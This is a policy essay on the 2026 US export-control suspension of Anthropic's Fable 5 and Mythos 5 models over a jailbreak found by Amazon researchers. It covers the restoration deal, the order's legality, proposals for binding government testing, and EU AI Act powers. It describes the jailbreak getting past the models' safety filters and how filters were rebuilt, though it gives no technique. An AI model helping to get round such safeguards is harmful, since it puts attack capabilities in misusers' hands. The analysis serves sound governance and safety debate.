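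The Amazon report may also have been only the last of several concerns that led officials to act. Several weeks earlier, they had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan repeat both claims, along with a source's reply that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked.

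This dispute fits Lutnick's stated reason better than the jailbreak does. A partner with access to Mythos could pass the model's abilities to a foreign intelligence service without defeating Fable 5's filters. But that risk justifies cutting off suspect partners, which Anthropic seems to have been willing to do, not shutting out every foreigner who used the public version.

On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including which tests he had relied on, who had carried them out, and whether the department had tested every company's models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anyone would need these facts to judge the order, and Lutnick did not supply them when he lifted it.

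### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. He cited an evaluation in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, assessed the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

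The main technical change was a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

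CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, its testing undermines the case for the order. But this account comes from the company whose safeguards were tested, and officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the controls if it broke its commitments. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to models and safeguards, computing power for tests, and staff to work beside the government's evaluators. Reporting malicious activity probably does more than the filter to address a fear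 of foreign spies, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Officials could have asked for all these promises without a shutdown, but Anthropic might have agreed to less.

The order affected other companies too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused one. Axios quoted a person familiar with the Fable 5 case who called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

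### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in private that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

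Export law has long covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Miami Herald). Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

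The government's lawyers would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it. They have at least two arguments:

- The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this arguably includes a model's answers, for example if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks.
- A foreign company could train its own model on an American model's answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology.

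Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick's order named the models rather than particular answers. Customers never receive a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It also doesn't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct much of the original code. Training a rival model on another model's answers is similarly laborious.

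The order's breadth is another weakness. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order also shut out Britons and Canadians. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law went this far, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The order might be unconstitutional too, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

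A narrower order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend but useless against jailbreaks. Customers could have kept using Fable 5, because its weights stay on Anthropic's servers, while some of the foreign engineers best able to repair its safeguards would have lost access to the weights.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to decide whether he had the power to impose them.

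### Proposals for binding powers

Supporters of binding powers used to argue mainly that a company can refuse a voluntary test. The Fable 5 case lets them also argue that if Congress gives officials no way to stop a model they fear, they will stretch a law meant for something else. A law written for the purpose could at least specify who must test the model, what counts as failure and how a company can appeal.

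| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Third parties | Block or reverse the release of a model that fails |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | Require a test before release, but not block the release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | The Energy Department | Bar a release if the developer doesn't take part |
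| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 | Licensed private auditors and CAISI | Fine developers that break the rules |

Anthropic modelled its proposal on aviation, where a regulator must approve a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. Amodei, who published the proposal two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The comparison with aviation overstates how mature AI testing is. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear, but developers and governments still disagree about whether a given jailbreak matters at all.

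Under OpenAI's plan, which Khan (2026) analyzes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a company would have to submit its model to CAISI but could release it anyway if CAISI objected or missed a deadline. If six models arrived at once and CAISI could finish only four reviews by the deadline, companies could release the other two without a completed test. CAISI's staffing therefore limits how strong the requirement is. The plan would also make companies liable for severe harm, so a bad test result could have consequences in court, but it leaves the details to Congress.

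Khan's larger worry is that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal tests are ready, leaving companies subject to neither. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, but there is no agreed way to measure some of those risks, such as a model's ability to improve itself.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would place the tests in the Energy Department. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department already has the NNSA and the weapons laboratories, so the choice makes sense for nuclear risks. It makes less sense for hacking, where the NSA and CAISI have more experience.

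The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies mostly on disclosure and audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety plans and hire auditors every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). CAISI would certify the auditors. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop models. Unions and consumer groups immediately attacked this provision.

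None of these proposals was in force in December 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when they introduced it. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal was still a discussion draft in July, when the Congressional Research Service described it. The narrower Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would establish CAISI in law but would not give it the power to stop releases.

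### The case against binding powers

Blocking a model can hurt defenders. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, organizations lost a tool they had used to find and fix flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Criminals could still use other models in the meantime. A law could reduce this harm by letting officials suspend the public version of a model while vetted defenders keep theirs.

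Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump official, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

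Secrecy makes both problems worse, because a company can't meet a standard it hasn't seen or show that officials applied it unfairly. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide their test tasks, but they could still give a written finding to company staff with security clearances. A judge or a second group of testers could then check that finding.

In June Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's version has four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have let officials and the company discuss the jailbreak's severity more precisely in those few hours. But the companies shouldn't also decide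 which score justifies a recall, because they lose money from recalls.

Even a good test produces false alarms, which matter more when each one can take a product off the market. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones. It will fail about 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so only about 27 percent of its blocks will be justified. If a second, equally accurate team must agree before a model is blocked, and the teams' mistakes are independent, about 1.6 dangerous models and 0.2 safe ones will be blocked. About 87 percent of blocks are then justified, but the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 10 to 19 percent.

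A first bad result is therefore a much better reason for a short pause than for a ban. During the pause, a second team can repeat the test and the developer can try to repair the safeguards. The law should end the pause automatically after a few weeks unless officials publish at least a general reason for extending it. Anthropic could have offered such a pause on 12 June. On the published evidence, it was right that the jailbreak was minor, but a voluntary pause of a few days would probably have harmed the company less than the suspension of nearly three weeks did.

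No American law of this kind would do much about foreign models. Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, and the order didn't cover it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals "don't care whether they're allowed to export something". Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking, so blocking an American model can give defenders at most about that much extra time. The delay can help if defenders use it to repair their systems, so officials should warn them before restricting a model or at the same time.

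### The European Union's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

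If a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission's scientific advisers raise an alarm, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the market, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies normally have a right to be heard first, whereas Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls.

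These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, so the Commission could act against a Chinese model as well as an American one. They also cover open-weight models with systemic risk. But the Commission can't erase copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker in another country can ignore a European sales ban.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. The Commission can still ask whether a commercial model would help hackers or bioterrorists, because the Act counts such dangers as systemic risks. But the Commission has no spy agency of its own to tell it what a particular enemy lacks, and national intelligence services may not want to share what they know. Its evaluations will therefore probably resemble a strict outside check on a developer's safety review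 more than the tests that the NSA or UK AISI can run with classified help.

The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but it could not have made Anthropic switch Fable 5 back on. European officials complained to Semafor in June about depending on decisions in Washington.
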